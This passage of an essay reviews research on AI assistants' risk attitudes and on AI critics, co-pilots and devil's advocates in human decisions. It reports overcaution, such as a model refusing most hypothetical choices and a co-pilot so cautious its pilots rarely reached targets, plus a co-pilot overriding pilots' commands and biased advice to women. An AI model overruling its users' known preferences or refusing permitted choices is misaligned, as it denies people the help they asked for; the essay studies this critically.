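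Most people are risk averse, so a moderately cautious default can be justified without this principle. The principle is needed to justify a default that is more cautious than the typical user, and it applies only while the user's attitude to risk is unknown. Once the developer learns that attitude, Buchak's rule is to follow it. The principle therefore doesn't justify an assistant in continuing to overrule a preference it knows about, unless other people are at risk.

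Developers' incentives are also a reason to distrust their judgement about how cautious an assistant should be. Courts are more likely to compensate people for losses than for missed gains, so a developer who makes an assistant too cautious may never hear about it. The level of caution that best avoids complaints could be well above the level users would choose with full information.

A cautious assistant can also give up more when it makes many decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would turn down a single flip, which loses money half the time. But 100 flips gain $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. An assistant that refused every such bet would give up that gain to avoid a small overall risk. This reasoning fails if the bets tend to lose together, as investments do in a crash, or if one early loss could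 ruin the user.

### How cautious current models are

An assistant has some attitude to risk even if nobody chose it. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this attitude in nine language models. In one test, a model repeatedly chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens or none. The researchers raised the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 and estimated where the model switched to it from the gamble. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a switch at about 9.5 counts as risk neutral, and an earlier switch counts as risk averse.

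| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, were close to neutral in both cases. Five of the nine were more cautious for a person than for themselves, although Llama only moved from slightly bold to neutral. So more than half of the models showed little or no risk aversion when choosing for a person.

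Most people are risk averse, so an assistant that maximises the average payoff takes more risks than its typical user would, which is the opposite of what a defender of caution would want. The newer models also tended to ignore the circumstances of a decision. Mikaelson and colleagues found that when a model chose the option with the higher average payoff, 35% of GPT-4o's answers and 93% of GPT-5.6's never discussed the scenario.

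Some models were more cautious with larger sums. One gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. Gemini and Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average to avoid the risk when the average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. For Sonnet 5, the share rose from 10% to 24%. An assistant that a user has tested on small purchases could therefore be much more cautious with large investments.

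Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. It was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, a pension fund for teachers had to choose between a sure return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5's explanation was that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. Someone with no special dislike of risk could agree, because this is a claim about how much the money is worth to pensioners. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate this reason for caution from a dislike of risk itself.

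Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused 69% of the time when asked to choose tokens for a person. In a scenario about how much independence an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure option was. Whatever causes these refusals, a sensible level of caution shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

These choices were all hypothetical and had even odds, so they may not predict what an agent does with a real bank account. A study with more varied tasks had somewhat different results. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six slightly older models and 100 people steer a simulated drone, decide how urgently patients needed care, and invest money. The models and people also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, so the researchers could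 tell whether an agent that took a risk had rated the danger as low or had gone ahead despite rating it as high.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The perfect agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated it after excluding Grok 4, which didn't fit the pattern. Still, it suggests that testing a model in one area can give some indication of how it will behave in another.

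Sun and colleagues also found that the models clustered near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. If that is right, people at either extreme already happen to have assistants whose risk attitudes differ from their own. The study may exaggerate the difference in range, because six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups varied equally. Its models also look more cautious than most of those in the benchmark. This could be because models are more likely to calculate the average outcome for a bet with stated odds than for a patient with a falling pulse.

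### Financial advice

AI models recommend less investment risk than professional advisers in one study, but the size of the gap depends on the model. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked 190 professional advisers to recommend one of seven portfolios to each of ten fictional clients, then gave the same cases to ChatGPT and Gemini. The advisers' average choice was 3.68, where 7 is the riskiest. The AI recommendations were lower, by amounts ranging from 0.19 steps for one version of ChatGPT to 1.15 steps for one version of Gemini.

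They estimate that each step down costs about one percentage point of return a year. Their abstract gives the total cost as 1% to 7% of the client's wealth after 20 years, but that seems too low. If the advisers' portfolios earned 5% a year, the smallest gap would leave a client with about 4% less over that period, and the largest with about 20% less.

The AI was not necessarily too cautious for the clients. The advisers held 41% of their own portfolios in shares, while their real clients held 28%, and advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. They worked in private banking, where more than a third of their clients had over $30 million. They answered the survey in 2019 and 2020. An AI could be more cautious than these advisers and still match an ordinary saver's attitude to risk.

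AI financial advice can involve more risk than people take now. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts requesting help with their finances, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's answers for the rest of their lives. More than 99% would own shares at some point, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion in shares would fall after age 45. For most respondents, following the advice would be closer to standard economic theory than what they were already doing. Someone with all their savings in a bank account would have to take more risk to follow it.

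The model also recommended putting less money in shares when the prompt came from a woman or from someone who knew less about finance. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to the prompts and found that about a third of the gender gap came from the model's response to the label. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote, which might reflect real differences in what they want. The response to the label is harder to defend as serving the user, because the same request got more cautious advice when it was labelled as coming from a woman.

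### Co-pilots that change the pilot's commands

An adviser can only recommend caution, while a co-pilot that shares the controls can impose it. Researchers have built such co-pilots in several ways. In Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the co-pilot estimates a value for every possible command, rules out the worst ones, and carries out whichever remaining command is most similar to the pilot's. If Q(a) is the estimated value of command a, the co-pilot allows it when

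Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)].

With α = 1 the pilot has full control, and with α = 0 the co-pilot always picks the best command. Suppose the worst command is worth 0 and the best is worth 10. At α = 0.6, the setting used in the human experiment, the co-pilot would replace a pilot's command worth 3 with the most similar command worth at least 4.

*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes a co-pilot that adds a correction to the pilot's command. It is trained to make its corrections as small as possible while keeping a safety score above a set level. Corrections are kept small because a co-pilot trained only to avoid collisions could cancel every command and keep the craft still. A simpler method averages the two commands, so if the pilot commands 2 metres per second and the co-pilot commands 0, the craft moves at 1.

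Reddy and colleagues tested their co-pilot with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with the co-pilot's help. The co-pilot couldn't see the flags, so the teams landed successfully more often than it did alone, but they also crashed more often. The teams therefore achieved complementarity in successful landings but not in avoiding crashes.

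In a smaller test, four people landed a real drone with its camera pointed at a chosen object. The co-pilot knew where the landing pad was but not which object to film. The pilots tended to turn the camera first and then leave the flying to the co-pilot, in effect dividing the work.

Schaff and Walter's co-pilot didn't know where the pilot wanted to go. It was still very helpful in Lunar Lander, where the 16 participants succeeded about 90% of the time with it. Another 16 people flew a simulated drone to a target. Eleven of them crashed significantly less with the co-pilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The co-pilot often overrode their commands to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time.

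Researchers trained a separate co-pilot with each type of simulated pilot. One type was slow to change commands, and another pressed random buttons half the time.

| Simulated drone pilot | Co-pilot | Reached target | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | None | 68% | 23% |
| Slow | Trained with slow pilots | 6% | 0.8% |
| Slow | Trained with random pilots | 70% | 20% |
| Random | None | 77% | 21% |
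| Random | Trained with random pilots | 92% | 0.2% |

The co-pilot that trained with slow pilots prevented nearly all their crashes, but with its help they almost never reached the target. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a crash is. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 and running out of time is worth 0. The slow pilot does better with this co-pilot only if a crash is worth less than about −2.7, and if a crash is worth less than about −7.5, it is better not to fly. An extremely cautious co-pilot is therefore worth having only between these two values, which isn't a very wide range. The random pilots crashed less and reached the target more often with their co-pilot, so making flights safer doesn't always make them less successful.

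In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) asked 28 people to land a real drone on one of several platforms from a position where it was hard to judge depth. The assistant averaged its commands with the pilot's and didn't know in advance which platform the pilot had chosen. With its help, successful landings rose from 51.4% to 98.2%.

These experiments are good evidence for shared control but weaker evidence for caution. The co-pilots could react faster than novices or sense distances better, so they would probably have helped even with the same attitude to risk as the pilots. To test caution itself, researchers would need to give people co-pilots that differed only in how much danger they allowed. Reddy and colleagues came closest when they varied α with simulated pilots. For slow and error-prone pilots, a value of about 0.5 worked best,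 so some overriding was better than none and better than total control.

### If the user takes more risks in response

People may behave less carefully when they feel protected, which is called risk compensation. Suppose a co-pilot prevents three in four of the crashes that a pilot's risky manoeuvres would otherwise cause. If the pilot responds by attempting four times as many risky manoeuvres, there will be as many crashes as before. The pilot may still benefit by arriving sooner or having more fun, but people on the ground will be no safer, which is a problem for anyone who wanted a cautious co-pilot to protect them.

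The drone experiments suggest that short-term compensation doesn't cancel out the benefit. Schaff and Walter let participants practise with the co-pilot before testing them, and most still crashed less. But each participant made only 20 test flights with it, too few to show whether people become careless over months of use. The stakes were also low, since a crash destroyed only a simulated drone.

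Developers can prepare for some of this adaptation. Backman and colleagues trained their assistant with simulated pilots who varied in aggressiveness and in how readily they followed its commands. An assistant trained only with careful pilots may respond poorly to one who relies on it to prevent every accident. An assistant could also limit compensation by making its corrections noticeable, so that pilots know how often they would have crashed without it.

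### Cautious advice

Advice can make people safer only if the user accepts it. Users have reason to give less weight to frequent warnings, as in the example of the manager and the sceptical adviser, but they don't necessarily ignore them. In Inkpen and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted correct recommendations about equally often from an AI that was quick to flag a problem and one that was reluctant to. People might respond differently to a cautious doctor or financial adviser.

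An assistant can also be cautious through selective prediction, which means withholding answers that are likely to mislead and telling the user to decide alone. Designers often assume that people will then do as well as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none, and each disease had its own treatment.

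The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with AI. Half of them, chosen at random, saw all its predictions. For the others, the AI withheld some predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". A real system would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong, perhaps from its own uncertainty. Here, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones to make the system less perfect. These are the results for the predictions they marked for withholding:

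| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions restored almost all of the lost diagnostic accuracy but less than half of the lost treatment accuracy. It eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the diseases with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily.

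If that is right, an AI that is cautious about its own mistakes can make its user less cautious about missing a disease. In acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be more harmful than treating unnecessarily, so this could harm patients overall. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The study's main planned measure was diagnostic accuracy, and the increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference.

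The table also leaves out the cases where the AI was useful. Of its 135 predictions, 107 were mostly right, and the researchers always showed them. Weighted by group size, clinicians' treatment decisions were roughly 73% accurate without the AI, 75% with all its predictions and 77% with selective prediction. So withholding predictions probably helped overall, although a real system couldn't choose which ones to withhold so well.

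Experience with AI may reduce the harm. Among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with selective prediction than without AI. Among those who had, it was only two points higher. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference might have another cause. A hospital could try training staff with cases in which the AI withholds a prediction and the patient turns out to have the disease.

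## The view that the assistant should argue against the user

An assistant could share its user's values and attitude to risk but still be instructed to argue against that user. If a hiring committee favoured one applicant, the assistant would argue for another, and if the committee changed its mind, the assistant would switch sides. That would make it a devil's advocate, a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever its own view.

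The case for this design is that people who agree early often stop looking for reasons they might be wrong. A committee can settle on an applicant before anyone mentions a bad reference, perhaps because the one person who knows about it doesn't want to spoil the mood. With an assigned critic, someone always looks for objections, and nobody has to risk their standing by volunteering. Such an assistant is also much easier to build than one tuned to a particular user's mistakes, because it only needs to know what its users currently prefer, not how they weigh different errors or where they usually go wrong.

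### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers studied this technique long before language models existed. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups in earlier studies performed better with a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than with expert advice that nobody challenged. A devil's advocate only has to criticise the original plan, while in dialectical inquiry one side presents a plan and the other presents a rival plan with opposite assumptions.

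Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry have also done better than asking a group to reach a consensus. To try to explain why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the quality of each group's recommendations with the average quality of its members' individual recommendations. Groups that used either method did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. They concluded that the two methods make better use of each member's abilities.

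Beating the average member is a fairly easy test, though. Suppose three people's individual plans would score 50, 60 and 85 out of 100. A group that produced a plan scoring 70 would beat the average of 65, but it would do much better by adopting the best member's plan. For a human-AI team, beating the average in this way would be closer to augmentation than to complementarity.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants were more satisfied with it. If that holds more widely, an assistant may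 need to propose a workable alternative as well as find faults in its user's plan.

### Authentic and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that devil's advocates are less useful than people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to three other people, all of which the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. This dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

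Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, while those who had heard an authentic dissenter thought about the case in new ways. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three versions of a devil's advocate. The group either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or didn't know what the advocate believed. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than all three. So a critic who believes what they are saying may still help less if everyone knows that somebody told them to say it.

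Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar pattern in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, an experiment with 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and had a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their choice, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

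These three experiments on dissent measured thoughts, solutions and the search for information, so they don't show that authentic dissent leads to more correct decisions. They also don't show that a devil's advocate is useless. They held devil's advocates to a higher standard than the management studies did, by comparing them with real dissenters and not just with groups that sought consensus. A manager whose whole team agrees has no real dissenter to turn to and might still do better with a devil's advocate than with nobody.

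### Can a language model avoid the problem?

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives some reasons for thinking that a language model can play devil's advocate well. People in that role often argue badly because they don't believe their own case, and they may worry that the group will reject them. A language model has no friendships to protect and can write a fluent case for almost any position. Chiang and colleagues even suggest that it could present "genuine opposing viewpoints".

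That last suggestion is hard to accept, because a model instructed to oppose whatever the group prefers is playing a role, just as a person would be. Better arguments may not solve the problem, because in Nemeth's experiment the same arguments had a different effect once people knew the dissenter was playing a part. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A chatbot can reply to their arguments, but it won't change its position if its instructions are to keep objecting.

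Authentic dissent also deserves more weight than a devil's advocate's because the objection itself is evidence about the plan. Suppose a group is 70% sure that a plan is sound, and a colleague who judges plans independently is right 70% of the time. If the colleague objects, the group's confidence should fall to 50%. If a devil's advocate objects, it should stay at 70% unless the content of the argument changes the group's mind, because the advocate would have objected to any plan.

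That content is valuable if objections to bad plans are stronger than objections to good ones. Suppose the group drops a plan whenever it hears an objection that seems strong, and otherwise goes ahead. A discerning advocate finds a strong objection to 60% of unsound plans and 10% of sound ones. A merely fluent advocate produces a strong-seeming objection to 60% of all plans, sound or not. Over 100 plans, 70 of them sound, the averages are:

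| | Sound plans kept | Unsound plans dropped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Discerning advocate | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Fluent advocate | 28 | 18 | 46 |

A language model could be either kind of advocate, because it may know about real problems the group has overlooked but can also write a persuasive case against a good plan. A group that realised this could ignore the fluent advocate and be right 70 times, but it would then gain nothing from having one.

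An assistant could partly avoid this problem by objecting only when its own assessment differed from the group's. Its disagreement would then be evidence, like the colleague's. The AI critics in the trials below instead objected at set points, when a group agreed quickly, or when someone defended a particular position.

### The first experiment with an AI devil's advocate

Chiang and colleagues were the first to give an AI-assisted group a devil's advocate that ran on a language model, though other researchers have tried chatbots that challenge people's opinions and panels of AIs that disagree with one another. They recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups of three, though some groups lost a member. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions from a short profile, saw an AI adviser's prediction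 and discussed the case by text chat. They could then change their predictions, and the majority's prediction became the group's.

The researchers deliberately made the AI adviser flawed by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous non-juvenile offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The omitted group made up a quarter of the cases, so the adviser's overall accuracy was about 56%. Participants had reason to expect better, because it had been right in six of their eight practice cases, none of which involved the omitted group.

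The devil's advocate was a separate program that used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It argued either against the AI adviser's prediction or against the view that most of the group started with. In some groups, it asked three short questions at the start of the discussion and then stayed silent. In others, it checked after each message whether the writer was defending the position it had to oppose, and if so, it challenged their reasoning.

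| Devil's advocate | Groups | Accuracy compared with no devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Opening questions, against the AI | 28 | No significant change |
| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | Higher (p = 0.047) |
| Opening questions, against the majority | 23 | No significant change |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | No significant change |

Some cases were harder than others, so the researchers measured accuracy in standard deviations from the average for each case. The interactive critic of the AI raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). A group is either right or wrong about a case, so one standard deviation can't be much more than 50 percentage points. The improvement was therefore at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a decision over eight cases.

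This is weak evidence that the critic worked. The researchers compared four designs with groups that had no devil's advocate. Even if no design had any effect, four independent tests would have a nearly one in five chance of producing at least one significant result. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the researchers also tested each design on two other outcomes. Critics of the AI did slightly better than critics of the majority, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.064). The experiment also had so few groups that it could easily have missed a real benefit from the other designs.

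No critic design significantly reduced groups' reliance on the AI when it was wrong, although the researchers had hoped critics would do this. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the types of defendant in the AI's training data. The AI was usually right about these, so the critic usually argued for the wrong answer. If the gain was real, it probably didn't come from people accepting the critic's conclusions. Groups with this critic wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, so they may have considered the cases more carefully.

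Because the AI adviser was often wrong, opposing it was also less risky than it would often be. Across all the cases, a critic of this adviser argued for the right answer about 44% of the time. If the adviser had been right 95% of the time, its critic would have argued for the right answer only 5% of the time. Chiang and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for a more or less accurate AI.

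Participants didn't seem to notice any improvement. Those who had an interactive critic of the AI rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for those whose critic only asked opening questions about the AI. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.8 against 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused some discord. Some participants made fun of the critic when it asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and others ignored it when it repeated itself. When it asked one group to consider that a defendant's current charge was minor, a participant pointed to the defendant's 19 earlier crimes and said there was "no time to rethink".

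The most important result for the view that an assistant should argue against its user may be that challenging the majority had no clear benefit. The only design that seemed to help was one in which the model argued against another AI. Chiang and colleagues think the model may have failed to argue persuasively for the minority view, a weakness Nemeth also saw in human devil's advocates. They also suggest it may have threatened people's confidence. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic challenged the majority than when it challenged the AI, which fits the idea that people find it easier to hear criticism of a computer than of themselves.

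### Facilitators that can disagree

In later trials, AI has also acted as a facilitator, managing the discussion by summarising it or inviting quiet members to speak. These trials use hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only by combining information that its members hold separately. Groups often fail at these tasks because they spend most of their time on facts everyone already knows.

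In a preregistered experiment, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. On a scale that added a point for each good fact and subtracted one for each bad fact, the best city scored 6 and the next best scored 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that every member's set favoured the second-best city. Groups had either no facilitator, a message encouraging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

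Groups with the AI facilitator shared more information, largely because the least active members took part more. Neither the AI facilitator nor a human one had a significant effect on the groups' final choice. The experiment shows that a more complete discussion won't necessarily overturn a shared mistake. It doesn't test devil's advocacy, because the facilitators had no instructions to argue against the group.

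Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with a facilitator that could also disagree. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it posted that kind of message. Quick agreement without objections raised the score for devil's advocacy, and devil's advocate messages made a case for a rival candidate. The facilitator had no information about the candidates' records beyond what people said in the chat.

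Some groups shared a facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private one. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without one. The improvement is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for the two kinds combined).

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocate, because no group had one without the summaries and prompts. Nearly every participant with a facilitator saw a summary, while 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. Comparing this trial with the one by Alsobay and colleagues doesn't isolate the devil's advocate's effect either, because the two trials differ in too many ways.

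| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | A different candidate for each member |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when a score passed a threshold |
| Played devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Effect on the decision | Not significant | 33% correct without it, 57% with it |

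The members' starting information may matter most. In the job task, one member's own facts favoured the best candidate, so most groups probably had an authentic dissenter. In the city task, nobody's own facts gave them a reason to speak up for the best city. A facilitator that helps a group listen to a dissenter could therefore work in the job task and fail in the city task, even if it never played devil's advocate.

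An exploratory analysis by Córdova and colleagues is consistent with this. They worked out how many members of each group knew enough by the end of the discussion to identify the best candidate. When only one member did, 42% of groups with a facilitator still chose correctly, compared with 25% of those without. These figures cover only 65 groups, so they could easily be misleading.

Groups with a facilitator also agreed more, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a devil's advocate. They wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a facilitator could improve a group's score just by persuading the last member. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping groups agree rather than from making them question an early favourite.

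### Speaking up for a dissenter

An assistant could also help an authentic dissenter who is afraid to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose a new team leader or a contractor. The researchers gave seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and juniors reasons to prefer a bold one. Juniors also believed that part of their pay depended on what the seniors thought of them.

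Every group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o wrote its own counterarguments to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be speaking for the junior. These are the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales:

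| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI could also relay the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the AI made its own arguments. One said that when the AI objected too, they no longer stood out as the only person who disagreed. But having the AI relay juniors' ideas, which was supposed to protect them, made them feel less safe and more marginalised. In interviews, some said they had watched the group dismiss their ideas, and a senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

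If Nemeth is right that dissent works partly because people think it is sincere, the relay may have weakened the junior's objection. The objection was sincere, but the seniors could not know this and could treat it as a routine message from a program. The junior had to watch this happen without being able to claim the idea.

Lee and colleagues measured what people experienced and how much they wrote, not the quality of their decisions. Neither task had a correct answer, and the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that an AI can take over a person's dissent without weakening it.

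### Critics for people working alone

Most assistants serve one person at a time, so they can't rely on group discussion to test their objections. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) reported an experiment with 45 design students. Each student spent up to half an hour redesigning a website where residents report potholes and other problems to their city. They then had 15 minutes to review their ideas before revising them.

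Fifteen students reviewed their work without help. Another 15 followed a written guide to thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. The last 15 used an AI critic that followed much the same guide and raised eight objections on behalf of imagined residents, city staff and others. These students could mark each of the first four objections as useful or not and could tell the critic which parts of their design to leave alone.

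| Average per student | No help | Written guide | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Activity changed their thinking (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The AI critic led to more edits than no help, but not significantly more than the written guide. Han and Martelaro say in their abstract that students with the critic generated and discarded more ideas than those with the guide. But the difference in new ideas wasn't significant, and students with the critic deleted four ideas in total, compared with three for those with the guide. The clearest sign that the AI itself helped is that students said it had changed their thinking, but even on that measure, only the difference between the critic and no help was significant.

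Some of the changes look sensible. After the critic objected that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, one student redesigned a chatbot to pass people on to a call centre instead of answering every question itself. But nobody independently judged whether the revised designs were better, and the students' ratings of how well they had met the brief didn't differ significantly between groups. A critic that always finds eight objections will probably prompt some edits even to a very good design. Students marked about half the objections as useful, and one said the criticism of every aspect was discouraging. Han and Martelaro also warn that students might treat a design as properly tested because it has survived imaginary objections.

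An assistant can also criticize its own suggestions. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, call these criticisms provocations. Their system helped people shortlist items from a spreadsheet, such as charities that should receive a grant. It suggested criteria and, for half of the 24 participants, added a short warning to each criterion. For example, if it suggested considering how much money a charity had asked for, the warning might be that a larger grant doesn't always do more good.

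The researchers concluded from interviews, and from comments participants made as they worked, that provocations could make people think more critically about the AI's suggestions and their own reasoning. Participants' responses depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about the subject, whether they could act on the provocation, and how responsible they felt for the result. But the researchers found no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, how much they trusted the system, or how they rated their own reflection.

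The shortlists were somewhat more varied with provocations. For charities, the median similarity between participants' lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them, on a scale where 1 means that two lists are identical. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. Each group had only six people, and neither difference was significant. More varied lists also aren't necessarily better, and the task had no correct answer. So the study gives some evidence about how people think with provocations, but no evidence that they choose better.

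von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, argue that criticism works better when it draws on knowledge of the subject. They describe two systems, one that questions people about their interpretation of an artwork and one that asks software developers about privacy risks. The art system might ask whether a painting looks different if one knows that the artist made it during a revolution. Users had to write down their own thoughts before they got more help.

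Some users found the questions engaging, but others just wanted an answer. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending, while beginners sometimes took the system for an expert. This is a problem for any assistant that argues with everyone the same way, because the people who most need to question their views may be the least able to recognise a bad objection. The paper reports reactions from about a dozen users of each system and doesn't compare provocations with a plain assistant, so von Davier and colleagues can only speculate that more general questions would have worked less well.

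The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, which did have a correct answer, is less encouraging. Showing people examples that contradicted their guesses helped them less than showing them random examples. But the chatbot only chose the examples and didn't argue, so a good critic might do better.

### Challenging instead of recommending

Two projects would test more directly whether an assistant should challenge its user, but neither has reported results yet. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) plan to compare a "Challenger-AI", which questions a manager's assumptions and points out possible weaknesses, with a "Recommender-AI", which suggests what to do. They expect the challenger to improve decisions by making managers think through more information, but also to require more mental work. They intend to measure the quality of decisions and managers' confidence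 in them.

Even if managers did clearly better with the challenger, the result would be hard to interpret. The challenger only asks questions, so managers could do better just because they have no bad advice to follow too readily. A third group with no AI would help to show whether the questions themselves improve decisions.

The other project, which Just (2025) registered as *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, includes more comparisons. Participants assess a new idea with a supportive chatbot, a critical one, one that debates both sides or an ordinary one. Some also assess the idea before the conversation. Just planned to collect about 800 assessments from people who work in the relevant field and 150 from business students. Comparing the critical and two-sided chatbots is especially useful because it could show whether people need an opponent or only a fuller account of the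 arguments.

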